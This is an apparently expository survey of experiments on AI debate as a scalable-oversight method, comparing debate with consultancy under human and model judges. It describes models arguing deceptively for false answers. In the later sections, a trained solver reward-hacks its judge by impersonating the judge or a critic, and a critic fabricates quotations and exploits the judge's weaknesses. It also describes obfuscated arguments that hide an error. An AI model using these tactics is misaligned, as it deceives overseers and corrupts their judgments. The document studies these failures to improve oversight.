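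Debates between AI systems were first proposed as a way to train them. People can train a system by rating its answers, but only if they can tell good answers from bad ones. For questions too hard to judge directly, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested that two AI systems compete to convince a human judge. Each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

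In one of the paper's examples, the judge asks where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bali. Alice then says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which makes Alaska look better until Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one of them gives up because they don't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of answering Bob's case for Bali, she would have lost. The debaters follow a single line of argument rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, and the judge only has to settle the last point.

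A mathematical example shows why lying might be harder. Suppose Alice claims there are 170 primes up to 1,000, when there are really 168. She also has to say how many there are up to 500. If she correctly says 95, she is committed to 75 in the upper half, where there are only 73, and Bob points to the error there. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After about ten splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. A false total always leaves an error in one half or the other, so Bob can always find it. If Alice's total had been right, she could have answered every challenge truthfully.

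Most questions don't divide this neatly, and a liar may be able to make an argument whose error nobody can find efficiently. Irving and colleagues also worried about *belief bias*, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They thought someone could reasonably accept that debate works for telling a cat from a dog in a hidden photograph and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

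### Measuring what an opponent adds

In the original proposal, both debaters choose their answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Most experiments instead assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one. To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one persuader argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask questions. The assigned answer is right half the time, so accuracy in consultancy is 50% plus half the truth advantage, as in Jones and colleagues' study.

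In the first experiments with people, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested short debates written by humans about hard reading-comprehension questions. Neither one turn of argument nor two helped people find the right answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters could read a story that the judge could not see. Judges were more accurate after debates between people than after consultancy, but debates between language models did not help.

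A year later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got good results with language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges answered 47 questions about old science fiction stories they were unlikely to have read. A judge saw the question and two possible answers but not the story. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which had the story, each made three short arguments and could quote from it. Software marked quotations that matched the text as verified. Consultants could write twice as much per turn, so that judges read about the same amount in both formats.

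People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the answers. Language models acting as judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time in the same three conditions. The 88% is close to the 89% that people scored on a broader set of hard questions when they could read the text. But the 60% came from a separate experiment with only 24 questions, and the researchers chose the 21 human judges from 30 recruits for agreeing with one another and explaining their choices well.

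Even when the consultant had no opponent, people's accuracy was 78%, which means they accepted the consultant's answer 56 percentage points more often when it was true than when it was false. About 20 of those points would have been there without any argument, because people chose the true answer 60% of the time unaided.

### More persuasive debaters and consultants

Khan and colleagues also tested what happens as debaters become more persuasive. They measured persuasiveness by win rate, or how often the judge picks a debater's answer, which can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping answers the second time. The researchers then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to win 64% of their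 games, and one rated 200 points above, 76%.

The tournament had 20 debaters, built from four language models. One way to make a model more persuasive was to have it write several versions of each argument, 16 in the main experiments. A second model, which could not see the story, then chose the version most likely to convince a judge. Neither model was told which answer was correct.

Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the true answer. As they became more persuasive overall, this gap grew and judges became more accurate. Judge accuracy of 76% corresponds to an advantage of about 200 Elo points for the true side, and 88% corresponds to about 350.

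In consultancy, the same kind of optimisation lowered accuracy, because it helped consultants with false answers more than those with true ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for true answers and badly for false ones. Choosing among many drafts would then improve arguments for false answers more, partly by finding deceptive approaches.

This explanation should also apply to debates, so the opponent must be what reverses the effect. The researchers read every transcript that people had judged wrongly, and the mistakes suggest how the opponent does this. In 67% of the misjudged debates, the true side had chosen its quotations poorly, often missing one that would have settled the question. A better debater is more likely to find such a quotation. In 74% of the misjudged consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant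 defending a false answer. A better consultant is probably harder to catch. This is a conjecture, since the ratings came from model judges and the mistakes from human ones.

Some evidence suggests that the pattern holds for people. They were less accurate when judging debates between two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. However, the two weaker models produced very similar results despite a 139-point gap in their ratings, so people and models seem to be persuaded by different things.

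The result matters for the second step of the truth advantage test, where there is no answer key. Making persuaders more persuasive could make the comparison less informative if they argue the two sides in separate conversations, since the false side gains more, but more informative if they debate each other.

### Judges who start with a belief

Khan's judges knew almost nothing about the stories, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate overcomes belief bias. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. Participants judged claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, using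 sources that supported its arguments.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The paper's abstract says debate improved accuracy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, but these figures are debate's lead over consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The lead was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy, and the lead among sceptics was not statistically significant.

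Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the newest experiment, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments. People first said which of two general claims they believed, for example that humans have or haven't built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced the sample so that about half started with the correct belief. Each person then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

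One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic travel in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and gave up when supersonic travel proved unviable. In the first round, one debater pointed out that American regulators had prohibited civil supersonic flight in 1973 and that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that you can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

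Among the 92 people who only read a debate and answered again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Both papers also report how many judges switched, as shares of all judges. The table converts these to shares of the judges who were wrong or right beforehand.

| Judges and format | Accuracy before and after | Wrong judges corrected | Right judges misled |
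|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman, mainstream, debate | 64.2% → 71.1% | 43% | 13% |
| Rahman, mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% → 56.0% | 42% | 36% |
| Rahman, sceptical, debate | 62.0% → 69.0% | 46% | 17% |
| Rahman, sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% → 64.3% | 49% | 25% |
| Carro, debate | 41.3% → 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
| Carro, consultancy | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41% | 44% |

Debate corrected wrong judges no more often than consultancy did. It did better in both studies because it misled fewer of the judges who were already right.

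In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when a truthful consultant disagreed with them and 19% of the time when a deceptive consultant agreed with them. In debates, where they heard both sides, they switched 45% of the time, about the average of those two rates. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up 51% of the time when a deceptive consultant disagreed with them and 10% of the time when a truthful consultant agreed with them. The average of those rates is 31%, but in debates only 15% gave up the right answer. So hearing both sides helped judges who were right keep their answers more than it helped judges who were wrong correct theirs.

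Consultancy showed a truth advantage, since consultants who disagreed with the judge won 75% of the time when arguing for the truth and 51% when arguing for a falsehood. It lowered accuracy slightly, however, because more than 60% of the judges started out right. By the break-even formula, debate at its own persuasion rates would stop improving accuracy once about three-quarters of a group started out right.

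Deceptive consultants persuaded 61% of the mainstream judges who had been right, but only 39% of the sceptical judges who had been right. Truthful consultants did about equally well with both groups (78% and 72%). Perhaps sceptics are warier of an AI that cites studies, which would fit the idea that people check the source as well as the argument. But there were only 140 conversations, and the same people took part in several.

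Consultancy also looks worse than a real adviser would, because its consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. Rahman and colleagues' judges were right 84% of the time after a truthful consultant and 37% of the time after a deceptive one. If those rates held, an adviser that argued for the right answer more than about 70% of the time would leave people more accurate than debate did. That may be a reason to prefer an ordinary assistant when we know it is usually right, but we don't know this on a question with no answer key.

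### How solid the gains are

The 16-point gain that Carro and colleagues report is probably too high. Another 232 people, in two groups, read debates in the same way before discussing them, and they gained less. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. Debate corrected 35% of those who were wrong, as before, but misled 16% of those who were right.

Guessing could also explain part of the improvement. The 92 people started below 50%, so their accuracy would have risen toward 50% if they had all guessed again. But people who guess again should abandon right and wrong answers at the same rate, and these judges abandoned wrong ones three times as often. A control group that answered twice without hearing any arguments would have settled the question, but Carro and colleagues did not include one.

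They also tested whether the effect of a debate carried over to a different question on the same topic, much as Trouche and colleagues did with new puzzles. Accuracy after the debate was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on a different question beforehand, but this was not significantly better than chance. They say that the benefit transfers, but this result is too weak to support that claim.

People who discussed the debate afterwards with two or three others did not become more accurate. They were right 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% after it. Majority votes did better, presumably because most people were right by then. When the researchers sorted judges of the same debate into groups of three, the majority was right 43% of the time before reading it and 63% afterwards.

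People's confidence was a less reliable guide. After consultancy, Carro's participants were 73% confident on average, up from 57%, but no more accurate. Rahman and colleagues scored their judges' confidence with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, which is only slightly worse than the judges did after debates and better than they did after consultancies.

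Carro and colleagues ran similar tests with language models as judges, and debate mostly did not help. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% and that of Gemma, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The judges already answered most questions correctly without debate, so their accuracy had more room to fall than to rise.

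The researchers also gave some models a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief were right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after it, while those with a true belief went from 91% to 93%. Debate seems to have pushed them further toward whatever they had been told. The researchers note that the instructions asked models both to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise it for good reasons, so a judge that kept its view may have been following the first instruction. Discussion among copies of the same model also favoured the wrong side. In panels of three, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, compared with 18% for one who alone had the wrong answer. In panels of different models, the lone wrong judges gave up their answers more often than the lone right ones.

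### What the true side may owe to the design

Debaters in Khan's experiment could read a story that the judge couldn't, and much of what the judges learned was what the story said. The true side had an easier job because more of the story supported it, whereas moral questions usually have no hidden text for the true side to quote. Debate raised human accuracy by 28 points in that experiment, but only by about 7 to 16 points in the studies where judges didn't depend on a hidden text, though Rahman's debaters still had reference articles that the judges lacked. When Khan and colleagues gave model judges the same information as the debaters, debate generally didn't beat answering directly.

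Software-verified quotations also favoured the true side, because they stopped the false side from inventing a different story. Khan and colleagues tested this with model judges. Accuracy was highest when debaters could quote but not argue, and it fell when they could argue but not quote. In this experiment, the true side's advantage came from the quotations, and adding arguments to them helped the false side, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that truth wins through argument. Irving and colleagues had anticipated the need for evidence that can't be faked, noting that people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

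Verifying quotations doesn't prevent selective quotation, which the deceptive consultants relied on. In a debate, the opponent can correct for this by quoting the omitted passage. Khan's human judges saw both verified quotations and an opponent's arguments.

Khan and colleagues had the false side defend the wrong answer that the dataset's earlier readers had found most tempting, partly because models often conceded when they had to defend something less plausible. They kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. This makes the answer key reliable but excludes questions on which careful readers disagree, which include most disputed questions of value.

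Carro and colleagues wrote the false statements themselves, without having experts check them, and required each debater to argue consistently with the general claim behind its statement. The false side therefore had to maintain that reliable supersonic aircraft had never existed, or that astronomers had never confirmed a planet outside the solar system. In the original proposal, debaters can choose their own falsehoods and would pick ones that are easier to defend. Experiments with assigned wrong answers may therefore overstate how well the true side would do against the best available lie. But many judges started out believing the false statements, so the statements can't have seemed absurd to them.

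Judges' own knowledge may also explain some of the improvement. Their answers before a debate show what they believe, but they may know more than they can recall at that moment. Someone who first chose the statement about exploratory research may remember Concorde when a debater names it. This improves their judgement, but it depends on their already half-knowing a decisive fact.

Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by using obscure stories, but that left their judges dependent on quotations. Of the 16 who filled in a questionnaire, 13 said they mostly relied on quotations. Carro's judges had no verified quotations but could draw on what they knew. None of these experiments tested people who had neither quotations nor relevant knowledge. The nearest equivalent is Khan's test of model judges who saw only the arguments. They were less accurate than judges who also saw quotations.

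## Debates judged by language models

Human judges are slow and expensive, and researchers can only estimate what the judges already know. Most debate experiments therefore use a language model as the judge, usually one weaker than the debaters. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran a reduced version of Khan and colleagues' experiment in about four hours for around $60. A model can also judge the same debate many times without remembering its earlier rulings, so researchers can average out random variation. They can also control the gap between judge and debaters by hiding a text from the judge, choosing a smaller model as the judge, or preventing the judge from reasoning in writing before it answers.

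That gap stands in for a future one between people and AI systems whose work they must judge but can't check themselves. The comparison is imperfect because judges and debaters built in similar ways from similar data may share blind spots or favour models like themselves. In one small experiment, a GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater. People also react differently from models. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's answers but mostly not those of models. So model judges are useful for comparing formats under identical conditions and for finding tricks that work on at least one judge, but we can't assume that the same arguments would fool or help people.

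### When the judge can see the whole problem

Fleming used GPT-4 Turbo in every role, so the debaters' only advantage over the judge was having read the story. On 40 questions, the judge was right 40% of the time unaided, 82.5% after a debate, and 85% after reading the story itself. A lone consultant persuaded the judge on 39 of the 40 questions when arguing for the right answer and on 27 when arguing for the wrong one. The truth advantage was therefore 30 points, and the judge's average accuracy was 65% (Fleming reports 57.5%, which doesn't match the counts). The judge did better after hearing a truthful consultant than after reading the story, presumably because it mostly took the consultant's word.

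Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks in 2024, including mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge couldn't see the story, they found, as Khan and colleagues had, that debate beat consultancy and that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. When the judge could see the whole problem but was less capable than the debaters, debate did only slightly better than consultancy. Only one of the four judges did better with debate than unaided, and accuracy didn't rise with the debaters' persuasiveness.

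A replication posted on the forum LessWrong got much the same results with 100 grade-school maths problems, seven debaters and four judges. This isn't very surprising, because a judge that can solve a problem learns little from a debate about it, and one that can't may not be able to tell which debater made the mistake. In another small test, with 50 questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded 19 points more often with true answers than with false ones on academic subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advantage on yes-or-no factual questions was 0.3 points. Some debaters on scientific questions abandoned their assigned answers partway through, so the 19-point gap may partly reflect how models behave when told to argue for something false.

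In the same year, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained a model to win debates through self-play, in which it debated copies of itself. This made judges more accurate. However, the task was again a reading test with two possible answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether training helps when there is no text for the debaters to reveal.

### The agent score difference

Judge accuracy depends partly on who chooses the persuader's side. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, give the example of a judge that accepts whatever answer a model argues for. If the model may choose its own answer, this judge will be very accurate, because current models usually choose correctly. On a sample of the paper's maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 90% of the time. But the judge has no protection against a model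 that tries to deceive it. Assigning the answer at random creates the opposite problem, because half of the advice is then wrong by design.

Their alternative, the *agent score difference* (ASD), compares what a model would earn by arguing for each answer:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the model has argued for that. The two come from separate conversations, so they needn't add up to 1. If the judge ends up 80% sure of the true answer in one conversation and 60% sure of the false answer in the other, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A positive score means that a model rewarded for persuading the judge does better by telling the truth.

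The logarithm makes the score depend on the ratio of the probabilities. If they were 30% and 10%, the gap would still be 20 points, but the ASD would be 1.10. For their results, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a version based on the Brier score, which avoids infinite values when a probability is zero. Their formula simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), which is twice the truth advantage calculated from the judge's probabilities instead of its final choices.

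They tested it on 100 grade-school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as the agents. The last column is my conversion using the simplified formula.

| Format | ASD (Brier version) | Truth advantage in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 |
| One written argument | 1.23 | 61 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 |

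When the judge answers alone, the score measures how far it already leans toward the truth. A model would exploit this lean by agreeing with the judge. A 62-point advantage means the judge gave the true answer an average probability of about 81%. Debate raised this to about 85%, a small gain on problems that the judge could mostly solve alone.

The sharp fall in consultancy is more striking. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the judge became easier to manipulate when it could ask questions. They may be right, but the instructions also differed. Consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their answer or arguments were correct, while models writing a single argument were told that an opponent would argue the other side.

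### A critic that can agree

A debater assigned a false answer has to defend something it may not believe. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed this requirement. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic, and in the answer-only version the judge saw just the problem and the solution.

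The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out the rule behind a set of grids. Software could check every solution, but the judges didn't have the results. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. A judge that approves everything gets a poor score even if most of the solutions are right.

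| Debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

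The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the last two gains aren't statistically significant. The last column gives the share of transcripts in which the judge did its own checking, among those read where it reached the right verdict.

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps when the critic provides a "usable advantage", meaning that the critic is better than the answer-only judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and failed for the other two. But the first three were also the most capable, and five pairs are too few to separate the effect of these conditions from that of general ability.

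Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three pairs that benefited, judges who had seen a critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own score, so the critic's knowledge seems to have limited how well they did. The experiment therefore tests whether a judge can use a second opinion from a model that is free to give its own assessment. It doesn't test how well the judge would resist an equally able critic that had been told to deceive.

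Judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether or not they saw the rebuttals that followed the opening statements. Irving and colleagues expected debaters to narrow a dispute step by step to a point the judge could settle, but none of the benefit here came from that process. Judges may not need this narrowing when one good counterexample exposes a programming error.

### Debaters that learn from the judge

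Most of these experiments used debaters without training them further. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when debaters learn from the judge's rulings over a long training run. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model by rewarding it for answers that another AI system approves of. The model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task, which is called *reward hacking*.

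In one experiment, researchers trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't learn during the experiment. In the baseline, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which wrote a short response to the solution and received a higher reward the less the judge believed the solution.

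In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge or a critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver didn't learn to do this. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with a critic, and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. The 2-point gain from the critic is small, but the solver trained with one stayed near its peak. That matters more where there is no answer key, because nobody would know when to stop training.

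When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions from the same model and asked which was better, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline. So debate seems to help because someone looks for mistakes, at least when the alternative is a second solution from the same model.

The critic was not especially honest, though. One set of instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to errors that mattered, but it still received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. Late in training, it rarely conceded, and it quibbled about the wording of problems just as a critic told to attack every solution did. When the judge's reasoning was limited, the critic made up quotations from the solution and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made this weaker judge more reliable, though it hadn't helped the stronger one. This difference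 may explain why Elasky and colleagues, whose successful judges were already checking for themselves, found no benefit from rebuttals.

Kenton and colleagues also tested how hard it is to convince the judge of the truth. They kept the solutions fixed and used the answer key to reward only the critic. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. It could evidently learn to recognise right answers but had trouble getting the judge to accept them. The researchers suggest that the judge's rulings were too erratic to learn from, or that it was too reluctant to change its mind, but they didn't test either explanation. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, so we can't tell how large the difficulty is.

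### Judges that believe what they read

Some model judges change their positions readily. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) ran discussions among 32 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, about claims such as "Sea level rise is decelerating". Some copies started on the right side and others on the wrong side, and each read a limited number of the others' messages over eight rounds.

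In a separate test, single copies judged four false claims after reading messages recorded from one side. They were right every time after reading the correct side's messages, but only 0% to 17% of the time after reading the wrong side's, depending on the claim and where the messages came from. On average, the wrong side succeeded about 92% of the time, about 8 points below the correct side's 100%. Both rates are so close to the maximum that the test can't measure how much more persuasive the correct side's messages were.

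The group discussions went worse. Even when 24 of the 32 copies started out right, the correct side won only 28% to 45% of the time. Fukushima then reversed the wording, for example to "Sea level rise is not decelerating", so that agreeing was the right answer. The groups almost always ended on the correct side, with 98% to 100% of members right. This model tends to agree with whatever a claim asserts, so false claims have an advantage when the true side has to deny them. A second small model didn't simply agree with whatever was asserted, and a much larger one showed no detectable bias when tested on its own.

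This is another way an experiment can produce a misleading truth advantage. With this judge, truth would have nearly always won in a test using only true statements and usually lost in one using only false statements. Asking about each proposition in both affirmed and denied form exposes the problem.

### Whether skill helps the true side

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, greater persuasiveness made judges more accurate after debates but less accurate after consultancies. Jones and colleagues' results for lone persuaders fit the consultancy finding, since GPT-5 was more persuasive than people but had a smaller advantage when arguing for true conclusions rather than false ones.

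In the earlier example about good writing, arguments for the true answer made a better impression by 0.4 standard deviations on average. In a debate, the side that makes the better impression wins. If skill adds the same amount to both sides, the average gap between them does not change.

| Skill added to each side | Lone persuader, true answer | Lone persuader, false answer | Truth advantage | Accuracy in a debate |
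|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.5% | 50.0% | 15.5 points | 61% |
| 1 | 91.9% | 84.1% | 7.8 points | 61% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 97.7% | 1.5 points | 61% |

The judge is equally sensitive to good reasons in every row. In a debate, the two sides' gains in skill cancel out. As lone persuaders become more skilled, their success rates for true and false conclusions both approach 100%, so the gap between them shrinks. This shrinking gap therefore doesn't show that skill favours falsehood. But debate becomes more accurate only if skill helps the true side more than the false side, and people disagree about whether it does.

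One view is that skilled debaters are better at finding decisive evidence, and that more of this evidence supports the true side. This fits Khan and colleagues' finding that in most misjudged debates the true side had chosen its quotations poorly. It also fits the 2024 results, in which skill helped when the judge could not read the story but not when the judge could see the whole problem, since the debaters then had nothing left to reveal.

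The other view is that a skilled debater mainly knows the judge's weaknesses, which help it argue either side. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. They think training debaters probably leads to this kind of exploitation unless something restrains them. They needed a limit of 150 words or fewer to prevent it, and even then the judge's reliability did not improve but only held steady. In another experiment, cutting the training set to a fifth of its size hurt the model's ability to solve new problems more than its ability to persuade the judge on them, perhaps because a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next. In a similar project with easier problems, Wells and colleagues (2026) also found that the solver improved while the critic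 learned to win with spurious objections.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that debaters with higher expected scores also had a higher ASD, which seems to support the first view. But when both sides speak at once, the judge sees the same transcript whichever side we call the agent, so p(false) is 1 − p(true). Both measures then come from a single number, and they will tend to rise together even if skill has nothing to do with it. Khan and colleagues avoid this problem by basing their ratings on win rates.

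To settle the question, researchers would have to measure skill in that way and then have the same persuaders argue the same questions both alone and against each other. They would need to train the persuaders over a long period, because choosing the best of several drafts may never uncover the exploits that training finds. They would also need to vary whether the judge can verify any evidence, and have people judge a sample of the debates. If accuracy rises with skill only when judges can check quotations or calculations, then skill helps the truth by revealing evidence, and we would have little reason to expect the same benefit on questions without checkable evidence. If accuracy also rises without such evidence, skilled debaters must be helping judges weigh the arguments themselves.

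## Arguments too complex for either side to refute

In the original argument for debate, the judge has very little to do. In the prime-counting example, Alice and Bob disagreed about how many of 1,000 numbers were prime, and after ten splits the judge only had to check whether one number was prime. The same method works on other long chains of steps. Suppose Alice misreports the result of a 1,024-step calculation. Bob asks her what she had after step 512. Either that figure is already wrong or a mistake comes later, so Bob picks the faulty half and asks for her result at its midpoint. After ten questions they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. A calculation with a million steps would take 20 questions.

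Irving and colleagues compare judging a debate to watching two professionals play Go. An amateur can't evaluate the moves, but can count the score at the end and conclude that the winner is probably the better player. Although the game follows only one of a huge number of possible paths, it is informative because both players were trying to find the best one.

### How far a limited judge can reach

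Irving and colleagues used computational complexity theory to work out which questions such a judge could settle. They modeled the human judge as an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough standard for what is feasible to compute.

Working alone, this judge can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If an adviser gives it evidence, it can also answer some that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as whether a very large sudoku has a solution. If an opponent can then reply, it can answer questions of the form "Is there a move that works whatever the other side does?" Each further round lets it answer harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in *PSPACE*,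 the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if a debate can decide a problem at all, the judge needs to inspect only about log *n* steps of the debate, where *n* is the size of the question. Doubling the size of the question adds a fixed number of steps.

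These results assume that both debaters play perfectly, which can require unlimited computing power. The theorem also lets us choose a judge to suit each problem, so it doesn't show that human judges are good enough. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

The assumption about computing power matters most when Bob has to say which half of Alice's argument is wrong. He can count the primes up to 1,000. On a harder problem, he might have good reason to think that Alice's conclusion is false and still not know where she went wrong. If he guesses which half is wrong at each of ten splits, he reaches the faulty step about once in 1,024 debates.

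Irving and colleagues had noticed a related problem with simulations that involve chance. A dishonest debater could choose a slightly lucky outcome at every step, so that each step looked plausible but the final result was almost impossible. Checking any single step with their splitting method would reveal nothing wrong.

### Errors that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that human debaters could exploit this weakness. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who had helped write the original proposal, had people debate physics problems before judges who reasoned well but knew little physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

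The early debates exposed some simpler tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could say something vague and later claim whichever meaning suited him. So they let his opponent cross-examine a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the moment of the vague statement. If the teammate's answers didn't fit the later explanation, the opponent could show the judge the inconsistency. (With AI debaters, the opponent could question a saved copy of the speaker.)

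They found no such fix for the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument for a false conclusion that contains an error nobody in the exchange can efficiently find. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors would take an impractical amount of computing to find. The honest debater says it has factors, and supports this with a quick mathematical test and a two-step proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says it has none, picks some number X, and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it.

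One of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which, because anyone who could reliably tell could factor the number. She can only say that one of them is wrong, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the two steps of the honest debater's proof.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain why a mistake in her proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. If nobody finds a mistake, that is good evidence that there isn't one. They are more worried about dishonest arguments that look just like honest ones.

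They also give a logical recipe that works for any false conclusion. Suppose Alice wants to show that a bridge is safe when it isn't. She picks an unrelated question that neither side can settle, such as whether some huge number has an even number of prime factors. She then makes two claims:

- Either the bridge is safe or the number has an even number of prime factors.
- Either the bridge is safe or the number has an odd number of prime factors.

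If both claims were true, the bridge would be safe. Because it isn't, exactly one of them is false, and Bob would have to settle the question about the number to find out which. Alice can defend each claim in the same way, using a new unsettled question each time. Every round doubles the number of claims, but exactly one is still false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each about 99.9% likely to be true.

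In the physics debates, the dishonest side used claims about physics, since a judge would be suspicious of an argument about bridges that kept bringing up prime factors. It looked for a claim that would probably be true if its answer were right, had about a 50% chance of being true otherwise, and sounded like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this enough times, it either was defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to support its answer easily.

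Barnes and Christiano thought they could build flawed arguments too complex for either side to refute for every physics problem they had studied, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw except by examining every claim. The honest arguments were no simpler. Two of them had about 30 claims each when less than half written out. When the researchers followed these arguments down to claims that a judge could rule on, the debaters barely disagreed. The largest gap was between about 100% and 96% confidence, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

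This evidence consists of worked examples. Barnes said the team hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. The researchers were also less sure that obfuscation helps in a free-form debate, where a liar has easier tactics, such as changing the subject.

### A thousand steps, each 99.9% likely

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and each is 99.9% likely to be true. Anyone who looks at a single step will think it is sound. But if the steps are independent, the chance that they all hold is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

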